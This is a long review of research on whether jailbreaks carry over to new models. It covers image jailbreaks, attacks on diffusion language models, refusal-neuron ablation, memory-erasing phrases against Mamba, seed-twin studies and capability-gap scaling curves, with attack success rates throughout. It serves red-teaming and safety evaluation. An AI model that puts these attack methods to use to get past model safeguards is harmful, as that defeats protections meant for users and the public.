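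They then looked for easier conditions and found two in which transfer partly succeeded. In one, the source and target started from identical weights, but the target received additional training data. The judge's score for harmful replies rose from about 15% without an attack to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. In the other, the target was a later version of the source from the same training run. An image optimised after one pass through the training data partly worked on versions saved soon afterwards, but after three passes the score was about 40%, only slightly above the 30% without an attack.

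Attacks sometimes failed to transfer even between models that shared a starting point. Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others skip the first stage. Images optimised on a one-stage model did not transfer to its two-stage counterpart. Optimising images against eight close relatives of a target brought the score almost to its maximum for the other targets, but again failed on the two-stage model.

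Reusing the old image would badly mislead a tester here. After a few more training passes through the same data, the old image would look harmless, but rerunning the same method would probably quickly produce a new one that works.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that image jailbreaks can transfer. They mention a later paper that reported transfer to open models, and point to important differences between that work and their own. Gupta and colleagues' account, in which an image acts like an attack on a model's internal representation, would explain both why image jailbreaks broadly failed to transfer and why they partially succeeded between closely related models. Their text suffixes did transfer between some vision-language models, so the failure of image jailbreaks doesn't show that these models resist transferred attacks in general.

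### Diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of blanks. At each step it predicts all the missing tokens, using the text on both sides of each gap, and keeps some of the predictions. LLaDA and Dream are the open diffusion models that researchers study most often.

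Older attacks often do poorly on these models. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied GCG to LLaDA-1.5, which was forced to write from left to right to suit the method. GCG succeeded on 16% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, compared with about 50% for Llama-3-8B in a separate study. Undisguised requests succeeded 10% of the time on LLaDA-1.5 in the main experiments, so GCG seems to have added little.

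He and colleagues propose that the repeated revisions are responsible. An early draft might begin with "Sure", only for later steps to turn it into a refusal. Suppose that a fraction δ of drafts are unsafe when the attack takes effect, and that each of the t steps that follow multiplies this fraction by some number α below 1. Then:

unsafe final responses ≤ δ × α₁ × α₂ × … × αₜ

If α were 0.7 at every step, ten steps would reduce the unsafe fraction to about 3% of its starting value. The researchers assumed this shrinkage, although they observed a downward trend for several attacks. They estimated the trend by searching drafts for typical refusal phrases, which is a crude test. By a similar keyword measure, the older attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 63% of the time on LLaDA-1.5, compared with 16% according to a more careful evaluator.

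One older attack, ReNeLLM, did not follow the trend. It rewords a harmful request and places it inside an innocuous-looking task. Rewording alone succeeded about 10% of the time on the two LLaDA models, while the full attack reached 63% and 64%. He and colleagues therefore dropped the rewording and kept the surrounding task, with some new variants. This simpler attack reached 86% and 87% on the LLaDA models and 33% on Dream. It also succeeded on five of ten requests to Google's proprietary Gemini Diffusion, though ten manual trials give only a rough estimate of the rate. Researchers already knew of this weakness from autoregressive models, and exploiting it required only text prompts.

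A larger adaptation had a larger effect. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts by repeatedly mutating and selecting them. The adapted version reuses the harmful answer that AutoDAN drew from an autoregressive model, instead of the prompt that produced it, and relies on the diffusion model's tendency to fill gaps. In the bookshop example, the attacker would give the chatbot a summary of the last chapter with most of the words missing, and the chatbot would complete it. The table gives success rates, in percent, on the 400 requests in HarmBench, another test set. DIJA is an earlier attack designed for diffusion models.

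| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised request | 17.7 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 29.0 |
| AutoDAN, applied directly | 11.5 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| PAIR | 43.6 | 41.4 | 1.5 | 40.0 |
| DIJA | 60.0 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 47.3 |
| AutoDAN, adapted | 76.0 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 61.3 |

On three of the four models, AutoDAN applied directly did worse than a plain request. "Directly" could mean replaying prompts built on another model or running the method afresh, so we can't tell from the low figures which of the two failed. In the adapted attack, the attacker must already have a harmful answer before the diffusion model can reconstruct it. The adapted figures therefore show that safety training doesn't stop the model from completing such text, but not how much an attacker would learn. The adapted attack also depends on the attack that supplies the answers, and it reached only 32%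 to 42% with a weaker one on the same autoregressive model.

PAIR succeeded about 40% of the time on three diffusion models and hardly ever on a fourth, Dream. Dream's large safety advantage under older attacks doesn't hold for attacks that exploit gap-filling. On JailbreakBench, He and colleagues measured the older attack ReNeLLM at 63% on LLaDA and 11% on Dream, while DIJA, which exploits gap-filling, reached 81% on LLaDA and 90% on Dream.

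Attack success rates vary between studies even when the model and the named attack are the same. For ReNeLLM against Dream on JailbreakBench, Gan and colleagues report 74%, while He and colleagues report 11%. Against LLaDA, the two papers' rates range from 34% to 78% across their test sets, but *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports 0.33%. Differences in judges, requests or generation settings may explain these gaps. Until someone identifies the cause, comparing a success rate from one of these papers with an autoregressive model's rate from another reveals little about the effect of architecture.

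*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides diffusion-specific attacks into those that change the masked sequence the model starts from, as DIJA does, and those that insert harmful text partway through generation. Both require more control than an ordinary chat window gives a user.

Bach and colleagues also measured the ratio between the probabilities a model gave to words typical of refusal and words typical of compliance before it had filled any blanks. This ratio distinguished undisguised harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well on three models, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90. For attacks that altered the starting sequence, the AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.49. Scores below 0.5 mean the attacks tended to look less suspicious than harmless requests. Safety training had evidently taught these models to prepare a refusal when the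 whole response was blank, and an attacker who could insert text first could get around it. The researchers added two measures of how the model's predictions change during generation. In their stress tests, every attack variant that escaped all three measures also failed to produce harmful content.

### What a new architecture can inherit

Some developers build diffusion models by retraining an existing autoregressive model, which saves much of the cost of pretraining. Dream and Fast-dLLM, for example, started from the weights of Qwen2.5. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) examined whether the original model's weak points survive this retraining. They located the small set of neurons most involved in refusal in Qwen2.5, then disabled the neurons in the same positions in the two diffusion models. On Dream, 73.2% of harmful requests then succeeded,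 compared with 1.9% before. On Fast-dLLM, the share was 86.3%, up from 7.0%. Disabling neurons located in Dream itself gave 86.6% on that model, so the positions found in Qwen2.5 worked nearly as well.

This kind of intervention on a model's internals usually fails to transfer between independently trained models. It worked here despite the change in how the model generates text because the weights had a common origin. Knowing where a successor's weights came from may therefore be more useful to testers than knowing the name of its architecture. But the result applies only to attackers who can modify the weights. PAIR's poor results on Dream suggest that prompts may not transfer in the same way.

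Adversarial prompts can also transfer from diffusion models to autoregressive ones. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model to generate prompts likely to precede a given harmful answer, without querying the target model. On Phi 4 Mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, at least one prompt succeeded for every request. On three versions of Llama 3 8B trained to resist attacks, at least one prompt succeeded for 98%, 100% and 88% of requests, compared with 20%, 8% and 1% for GCG.

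The paper attributes this transfer to overlapping training data. If both models have learned roughly the same relationship between prompts and answers, a prompt that one considers likely to lead to an answer should often elicit it from the other. Even a modest overlap is enough when the attacker can generate many samples and needs only one to work, so the high rates are possible even if most individual prompts didn't transfer. They show that a new way of generating text can give attackers a new tool against older models, even if it makes the new models harder to attack with old prompts.

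### State-space and mixture-of-experts models

A transformer can look back at any earlier token in its context. A state-space model such as Mamba reads the text once and keeps a running memory of fixed size, which makes long documents cheaper to process. At each token, the model updates its memory h using the new input x:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

The factor A, which depends on the token, determines how much of the old memory survives. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that certain short phrases keep A low and overwrite what came before. In a simplified case where A is 0.5 for six tokens in a row, about 1.6% (0.5⁶) of the earlier memory remains.

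The researchers gave models abstracts of scientific papers, inserted one of these phrases, added unrelated abstracts and then asked true-or-false questions about the first abstracts. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters scored only 0.242 without an attack and about 0.09 on average across seven phrases. A transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, scored 0.033 without an attack, which is too low for a useful comparison. SmolLM3, a more capable transformer, scored at least 0.98 with every phrase.

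The attack phrases were based on known prompt-injection strategies, such as telling a model to ignore earlier text. Here they did a different kind of damage, because Mamba lost the information even when it was instructed to disregard such phrases. Old attack inputs can thus expose a new weakness, which a tester could miss by checking only whether the model obeyed the injected instruction.

Hybrid models, which combine state-space and transformer layers, might recover the lost information by looking back at earlier text. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, scored 0.99 or higher with the plain-language phrases, but its performance collapsed when Le Mercier and colleagues optimised the phrases using access to a model's internals. Adding a memory-erasing phrase also made ordinary prompt injections significantly more successful against Jamba, but not against pure transformers.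 These experiments measured memory loss and prompt injection, so they do not show whether jailbreaks found on transformers work on state-space models. Le Mercier and colleagues say the adversarial robustness of hybrids is largely unexplored.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They usually still write from left to right, so a tester can replay old prompts and rerun methods such as PAIR unchanged. *Misrouter* (2026) identifies the router as an additional weakness, because an attacker who changes which experts handle a request may change whether the model refuses it. According to the paper, existing attacks on routing typically assume that the attacker can alter the model's internal computations, whereas *Misrouter* exploits routing through the input alone.

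An attack that depends on particular experts in a mixture-of-experts model would probably fail on a model trained from scratch. Expert 12 in one model may not have the same role as expert 12 in another, just as the internal representations of independently trained models may not match. Experts are more likely to keep their roles when a developer fine-tunes the same model, so testers would have more reason to retry the old attack.

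## When a model is trained again

A new architecture usually comes with new data, new random choices and new safety training, and any of these could stop an old attack from working. To judge how much the architecture contributes, testers need a baseline of models that share the same design and size and differ only in their training.

### One recipe, several runs

In pretraining, a network starts with random weights and trains on text in a random order. A number called a seed determines both. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested whether models that differ only in this seed are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

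The researchers began with DataDecide, a public collection of models trained with 25 different data recipes. A data recipe is a body of text plus a set of choices about how to filter and mix it. For each recipe, they took three 1-billion-parameter models pretrained with different seeds. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a judge model labelled every coherent reply as a refusal or a non-refusal.

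The design is modeled on studies of human twins. Two models built on the same pretrained model are like identical twins because they share everything up to their safety training. If such models agree more closely than models that share only a data recipe, the extra agreement must come from the shared pretraining run.

Random variation in the replies complicates the comparison. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Twenty replies give a better estimate of a model's non-refusal rate on a prompt, but even two identical models would not get exactly the same rates. Chang and colleagues therefore split each model's replies to every prompt into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed. If h is the correlation between the halves across all prompts, the reliability of the full set is:

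ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

For two models with reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ and a measured correlation r, the corrected correlation is:

corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

If the halves correlate at 0.90 in both models, each reliability is about 0.95. A measured correlation of 0.80 between the models then becomes 0.84 after correction.

The table gives the corrected correlations and two measures of how well individual prompts transfer. "Strongest prompts" are the 322 that worked most often on one model, and the table shows their success on the other model relative to the first. "Reliable prompts" had a non-refusal rate of at least 90% on one model, and the table shows the share that also reached 90% on the other.

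| What the two models share | Correlation | Strongest prompts | Reliable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

Repeating the safety training barely changed which prompts worked. Repeating the pretraining had a much larger effect, and also changing the data added little. The three changes ranked in the same order of effect for all 25 recipes.

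Some of the 0.811 correlation reflects agreement that any two models would show, because some jailbreak templates work on nearly every model and most models refuse certain requests. To remove these effects, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that combine 91 templates with 300 requests, and subtracted the general strength of each template and the general difficulty of each request. The gap in correlation between twins and models that share only a recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Which combinations of template and request work therefore depends heavily on the pretraining run.

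Results vary even when the seed is reused. The researchers pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, and the average correlation between the three models' results was only 0.844. Graphics processors don't perform every calculation identically each time, and in a separate check, runs from one seed already had slightly different weights after the first training step. A developer who repeats a pretraining run as exactly as possible would therefore still get a model with its own weak points.

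### Which prompts work, and how often

Despite these differences, a tester who replayed one model's strongest prompts on another run of the same recipe would have found many that still worked. They worked 93.1% as often as on the first model. Prompts chosen at random would have scored at least about 53% on this measure, because the judge counted 52.8% of all replies as non-refusals.

The ranking of attacks carries over less well. The most successful of the 91 templates on one model also ranked first on its twin 67% of the time, but on another run of the same recipe only 27% of the time. This is compatible with the 93.1% figure because several strong templates can have similar success rates, so a small change puts a different one first even though the previous one still works. Larger leads were more dependable. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed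 on another run 25.3% of the time, compared with 8.9% for leads above 20 points. Between twins, the figures were 2.2% and 0.05%.

The figures for reliable prompts understate how much carries over, because they depend on a strict cut-off. A prompt with a true non-refusal rate of exactly 90% would reach the cut-off in only about two-thirds of 20-reply samples, so some of these prompts would seem to fail even on a perfect copy of the model.

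Data matters much more for how often a model breaks than for which prompts break it. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in models' average non-refusal rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety-training examples. The estimate for data is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. A developer who changes the data may get a model that breaks more or less often, but the correlations suggest that retraining on the old data would also have produced most of the change in which prompts break it.

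Chance also affects comparisons of overall safety. A researcher who tested one model from each of two recipes would rank the recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each recipe. As an estimate for its recipe, a single model's average attack success rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. If a successor's rate is three points lower than its predecessor's, the difference may be due to chance. Testing three pretraining runs per recipe reduces the error to 1.99 points, but few developers would pretrain a large model three times for this comparison.

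The main limitation is model size. The gap between twins and models that share only a recipe also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but nobody has repeated the experiment on models as large as the ones companies deploy. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

The study also measures whether models refuse, not whether their answers are harmful. A model with 1 billion parameters can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer. The judge missed many refusals, and an audit of its labels lowered the estimated average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. These errors don't seem to explain the main result. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies by hand, twins still agreed more closely than other models from the same recipe, though the difference was 0.156, compared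 with 0.203 with the judge's labels.

### What fine-tuned models inherit

Many successors share a pretraining run with their predecessor, because the developer fine-tunes an existing model instead of starting again. The pattern of prompts that break a model can reveal this shared run. Chang and colleagues used it to correctly match all 75 pretraining runs across the two rounds of safety training, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to do so 98% of the time.

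Other researchers have used such patterns to detect modified copies of models. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) optimised harmless prompts that made a parent model slightly prefer one word over another, then checked whether other models had the same preferences. With access to word probabilities, the method recognised 90% to 97% of the further-trained versions of five parent models and almost never matched an unrelated model. The versions it missed had typically lost a good deal of general ability. A parent's internal response to harmful requests can also persist. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal directions, the internal patterns associated with refusing, and finds a similarity of about 0.5 even between a model and versions altered to remove its safeguards, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated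 families.

The same kind of fingerprint can fail on the next generation of models. *SRAF* (2025) describes inputs optimised on Llama 2 that produced the intended response at most 6% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, a later model from the same company. But researchers who build fingerprints want inputs that work only on a model and its descendants, so these results don't show how ordinary jailbreaks behave.

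*One Leak Away* tests this more directly by fine-tuning each of eight released chat models, which already had safety training, on five ordinary tasks such as maths and coding. Jailbreaks built with GCG on a parent model worked better on its descendants than jailbreaks built on unrelated models. Across the eight parents, though, they were only roughly a third to a half as successful as new ones built on the descendants. Prompts from the parent succeeded on both parent and descendant 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the parent, while GCG run directly on the descendants reached 30% to 70%. For seven of the eight parents, AutoDAN's readable prompts kept more of their effectiveness than GCG's, which fits the wider pattern of natural-language attacks transferring better than gibberish.

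The researchers also designed an attack to survive fine-tuning. It succeeded 63% to 89% of the time without sending any queries to the descendants. When they followed the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer, the attack still succeeded 54% to 76% of the time, a drop of 5 to 13 percentage points. These rates don't measure inheritance alone, because the attack often succeeded more than 60% of the time on descendants of other parents too. The fine-tuning was light, with a single pass through each dataset, so longer training might remove more of the vulnerability.

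In one tested defence, the developer secretly rearranges and rescales a parent model's internal weights before fine-tuning, in a way that leaves every output unchanged. The attack's success rate on the descendants of four parents then fell from 67–89% to 18–31%. Since the rearranged parent would answer every attack prompt exactly as before, the protection must come from fine-tuning changing the model differently. Evidently, a descendant may not keep a particular weak point even if fine-tuning starts from a model with identical outputs.

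*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that ordinary image jailbreaks rarely worked on fine-tuned versions of a vision-language model. But an attack designed to withstand the changes made by fine-tuning succeeded more than 86.5% of the time on versions of Qwen2-VL, including some that had received extra safety training.

A model's measured safety is a poor guide to how safe it will be after further training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in every case it tested. Five copies of a small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds, had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. But the models in *One Leak Away* still refused nearly all undisguised harmful requests after fine-tuning. The two studies used different tests and amounts of training, so they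 don't establish when fine-tuning is safe, but they show that a developer can't assume attacks will succeed no more often after fine-tuning than before.

Even models that behave alike can respond differently to the same further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount it had already been trained on. After identical supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. The researchers then trained all of them on general preferences between pairs of answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had finished pretraining on web text, compared with 24.0 in the copy that had finished on safety-related text. The safety text reduced the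 fall only when it came last. The experiment used undisguised requests, so it doesn't show whether resistance to jailbreaks follows the same pattern. But a developer who tests a model before its last stage of training could miss a difference that appears afterwards.

### Triggers and the type of safety training

The twins in Chang and colleagues' study received the same safety examples in a different order. A real successor may receive a different kind of safety training, which can matter far more than the order of examples. Meade, Patel and Reddy examined this in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), using GCG suffixes, or "triggers", that an attacker can attach to many requests. Earlier work had suggested that a trigger optimised on one model would generally work on others.

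Meade and colleagues tested 13 open models. Six had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons or ratings of answers. The other seven had learned to refuse mainly from example answers. The researchers subtracted each model's success rate without the trigger, to exclude requests that would have succeeded anyway, and counted negative results as zero.

Triggers optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of supervised models, transferred to some, but not all, other supervised models. The average increase in success rate was zero on three of the preference-trained models: Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling. Triggers didn't even transfer reliably between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

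That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Triggers optimised directly on the larger Llama 2 model raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points, so there was little success to transfer. Because the method struggled against preference-trained models within the 24 hours allowed for each search, we can't tell from the low figures whether a trigger that worked well on one such model would also work on another.

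A comparison among models built from the same Llama 2 base is more informative. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of it on different sets of example answers, one of which came from Llama 2's own preference-trained chat model. On undisguised harmful requests, the three looked almost as safe as the chat model, with harmful response rates of 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8%, compared with 0%. Yet GCG found effective triggers for all three within its first few steps, while the chat model resisted for much longer. Even the version trained on the chat model's answers learned to refuse without becoming as resistant to attack. Models that share a pretraining run can therefore differ in vulnerability when their safety training differs.

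It is unclear whether preference training itself makes the difference. In the talk *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents*, Reddy (2025) noted that developers of preference-trained models also attack them extensively before release and train against what they find. Reddy's team had also found Llama 3 easier to break than Llama 2, so newer models are not always more resistant. The 2024 results already included an exception, since triggers did transfer to OpenAI's preference-trained GPT-3.5, though hardly at all to GPT-4.

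Later experiments found more transfer. Ball and colleagues found suffixes that transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5. They generated 100 suffixes for every request, whereas Meade and colleagues optimised three triggers for each model or group of models, and a larger search is more likely to find the occasional suffix that transfers. In *One Leak Away*, GCG prompts built on Llama 2 7B's chat model succeeded on both that model and its fine-tuned descendants 24% of the time. Each of those prompts had to work for only one request, which is easier than finding a trigger that works for 25. These results do not contradict Meade and colleagues, who claimed only that GCG could not reliably find transferable triggers.

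Tests on newer models also show that attacks transfer better to related models than to unrelated ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports on prompt injections with GCG suffixes optimised on Qwen3-4B. Suffixes tailored to a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. The success rate of suffixes meant to work across tasks fell less, from 47.5% to 36.0%. Both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the multi-task suffixes reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests included only tasks on which the attack had already worked on Qwen3-4B, so these low rates reflect a failure to transfer rather than a failure to find a working attack. But the comparison can't show what stopped the suffixes, because the commercial models differ from Qwen3-4B in their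 data, pretraining run and safety training, and their developers may also have added filters or trained them against this type of attack.

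## When models become larger and more capable

The commercial models that resisted suffixes from Qwen3-4B were also much more capable than Qwen3-4B. Most successors are more capable than the models they replace, so testers need to know whether capability itself protects a model. A more capable model may be better at recognizing a disguised request, but it may also be better at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. Two large data sets from 2025 seem to conflict. In one, attack success falls steeply once the target is more capable than the attacker. In the other, a model's capability barely predicts its robustness (how well it resists attack).

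### The capability-gap curve

The first data set comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking language model with a target model. (Red-teaming is testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would.) The study measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from physics to law. The 22 attackers were open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The targets also included closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

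Models with safety training often refuse to help attack another model, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. The attackers then used PAIR, TAP, PAP or Crescendo, a method that leads the target towards a harmful answer over several turns. They had up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and an attack on a request counted as successful if any try worked. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept the best method's result.

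Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. Against any single target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which is nearly flat for very weak and very strong attackers and steep in between. A sigmoid becomes a straight line if each success rate p is converted to a logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of 2.2, and 99% has a logit of 4.6. Panfilov and colleagues converted the test scores in the same way. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, then:

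gap = logit(a) − logit(t)

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The slope k determines how quickly success changes with the gap, and b determines how often an attacker succeeds against a target with the same score.

With Qwen-2.5 32B as the target, the fitted values were k = 2.30 and b = 2.98. An equally capable attacker has a gap of 0, so the logit is 2.98 and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^−2.98), or about 95%. At a gap of −2, the logit is 2.30 × (−2) + 2.98 = −1.62, which gives about 17%. This target scored 0.56 on MMLU-Pro, so a gap of −2 corresponds to an attacker that scores about 0.15. Guessing would score about 0.11, so the lower part of this curve describes attackers that do little better than chance on the test.

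The curve for Qwen-2.5 32B was one of the best fits, with an R² of 0.82, meaning it accounted for 82% of the variation in success rates. R² was 0.29 for o3 and 0.09 for Llama 2 13B.

These curves show what happens to one model as its attackers improve, which matters for products already in use. Testers judging a successor need to know what happens as the target improves. To measure this, Panfilov and colleagues compared the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against each target with the target's own score. The success rate fell gradually as the target's score rose to about 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and rapidly beyond that. The fit had an R² of 0.83, but only after the researchers excluded four early Llama models (the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B) that resisted attacks much better than their scores would suggest.

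The excluded models show how much safety training can matter. The fitted curves imply that an attacker as capable as the target would succeed on about 2% of requests against Llama 2 7B, 14% against Llama 3 8B and 39% against Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama 2 fit is poor, so the 2% is only a rough figure, but Meta's later models of similar size were clearly easier for such an attacker to break.

When the researchers repeated PAIR with a second set of harmful requests, success rates were substantially higher but still followed sigmoid curves. A stronger attack method shifted the curve so that weaker attackers could succeed, but it changed the slope little. A curve fitted to the Qwen 2.5 family came close to the results for closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. The general relationship may therefore carry over to new models even if the success rate at a given gap does not.

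### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues used the median curve to forecast how well people will jailbreak future models. They treated a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and assumed that future models will score higher. On these assumptions, human success keeps falling as models improve.

The forecast also assumes that future developers will put about as much into safety training as the developers of the typical model in the study did, and that attacks by language models are representative of attacks by people. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people, unlike the attacker models in the study, learn from one success and apply the trick elsewhere. MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of attacking skill. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social science than with their scores in science and engineering,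 perhaps because persuasion helps. A weak model trained specifically to jailbreak others might do far better than its score suggests, although Panfilov and colleagues note that such models often do poorly against targets newer than the ones they trained on.

The choice of scale for measuring the gap may matter even more. If a future model scores 0.98, the gap for a human attacker is logit(0.898) − logit(0.98), or about −1.7, which is large enough to reduce success considerably. Panfilov and colleagues also tried defining the gap as ln(a / t), the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's score to the target's. This fitted the existing results marginally better, with an average R² of 0.66 compared with 0.64. But on that scale, a human's gap to a model with a perfect score is only ln(0.898 / 1), or −0.11, so the forecast decline would be much smaller. The researchers expect the logit version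 to fit better once more models score near the top of the test, but their data contain too few of these models, which are the ones the forecast concerns, to check this.

The curve suggests that testers who use an attacker model could misread a drop in its success rate. Suppose last year's attacker broke the old chatbot on 80% of requests but breaks the new one on only 20%. The new chatbot may have better safety training, or the attacker may be too weak relative to it. Repeating the test with a more capable attacker would help distinguish these explanations.

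### A correlation close to zero

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' capability with their robustness to attacks from a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. It measured capability with GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and robustness by the average success rate of a curated set of those attacks. Capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

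The paper on the competition, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and attack success. That is compatible with the Institute's R² of 0.097, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 in magnitude. If the comparison included all 19 models tested on the curated attacks, the 95% interval for the correlation between capability and robustness would be about −0.17 to 0.67. The data are therefore consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

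Comparisons between individual models are better reasons to doubt that capability is enough to make a model robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but not correspondingly more robust.

The UK AI Security Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their defences. It adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its safeguards don't improve with it. Suppose the bookshop upgrades its chatbot but keeps the old filter. The new chatbot can follow a cipher that the old chatbot couldn't and the filter still can't. A customer can now ask for the ending in that cipher, and have the chatbot reply in it, without the filter catching either message.

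### How far the study designs explain the disagreement

The two data sets differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Panfilov and colleagues | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Language models that adapt to each target | People, whose successful attacks researchers then tried on other models |
| Measure of success | Best result of any attacker and method | Average over curated attacks |
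| Capability test | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
| Targets | Models from 0.5 billion parameters up to o3 | Leading models |
| Setting | Harmful requests, with one safety prompt for all targets | Agents in simulated jobs, each with its own rules |

The attackers' ability probably explains a good deal. The strongest attacker model scored 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, below many of the closed models it attacked. The competition's attackers were people. If their score is close to the 0.898 that Panfilov and colleagues assume, they were still more capable than most of their targets, and the sigmoid is nearly flat in that range. On the curve for Qwen-2.5 32B, narrowing the capability gap from 2 to 0 reduces attack success only from 99.9% to 95%. The competition's results fit this explanation, because participants managed to produce every type of violation on every model. By a worst-case measure, all the models would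 have tied, so there would have been no differences to predict from capability.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the Institute used average attack success, which did vary between models. An average over replayed attacks also depends on how similar a model is to those on which people found the attacks. Two of the tested models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, were not in the competition, so nobody had tailored any of the attacks to them. That should have made these two relatively capable models look more robust than they were and strengthened the apparent benefit of capability, which makes the weak correlation more striking.

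A wide range of models also makes any trend easier to see, and Panfilov and colleagues included some that did barely better than guessing on MMLU-Pro. Among leading models only, differences in safety training can easily hide the effect of capability. The simulated jobs add further variation, since agents had different rules and attackers could hide instructions in the material that an agent read. Panfilov and colleagues removed one difference between targets by giving them all the same safety prompt. The choice of capability test probably matters less, because models that do well on one usually do well on others.

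Neither data set can show how much each of these differences contributes. But the conflict is smaller than the two R² values suggest. The R² of 0.83 excludes four models because their robustness was unusually high for their capability, and Panfilov and colleagues attribute such cases to heavy safety tuning. The Institute concludes that this kind of effort matters most. Both results are therefore consistent with a less capable model being safer than a more capable one, so a tester can't infer a successor's robustness from its benchmark scores.

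Success rates also don't measure how useful the answers are to an attacker. Jailbreaks can make a model less accurate, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports on 28 jailbreaks and five leading models. On four of five benchmarks, the loss of accuracy shrank as models became more capable, and it was negligible for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. A successor with the same attack success rate as its predecessor could therefore be more dangerous, because each successful attack gives the attacker more of the model's ability.

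### Size and adversarial training

Larger models are usually more capable, but developers can also make a model of a given size more capable by improving its data or training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) studies size more directly by comparing models within the same family. It uses Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same public data, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Both families are now old, so their attack success rates are a poor guide to current products, but the comparisons between sizes are more likely to remain useful.

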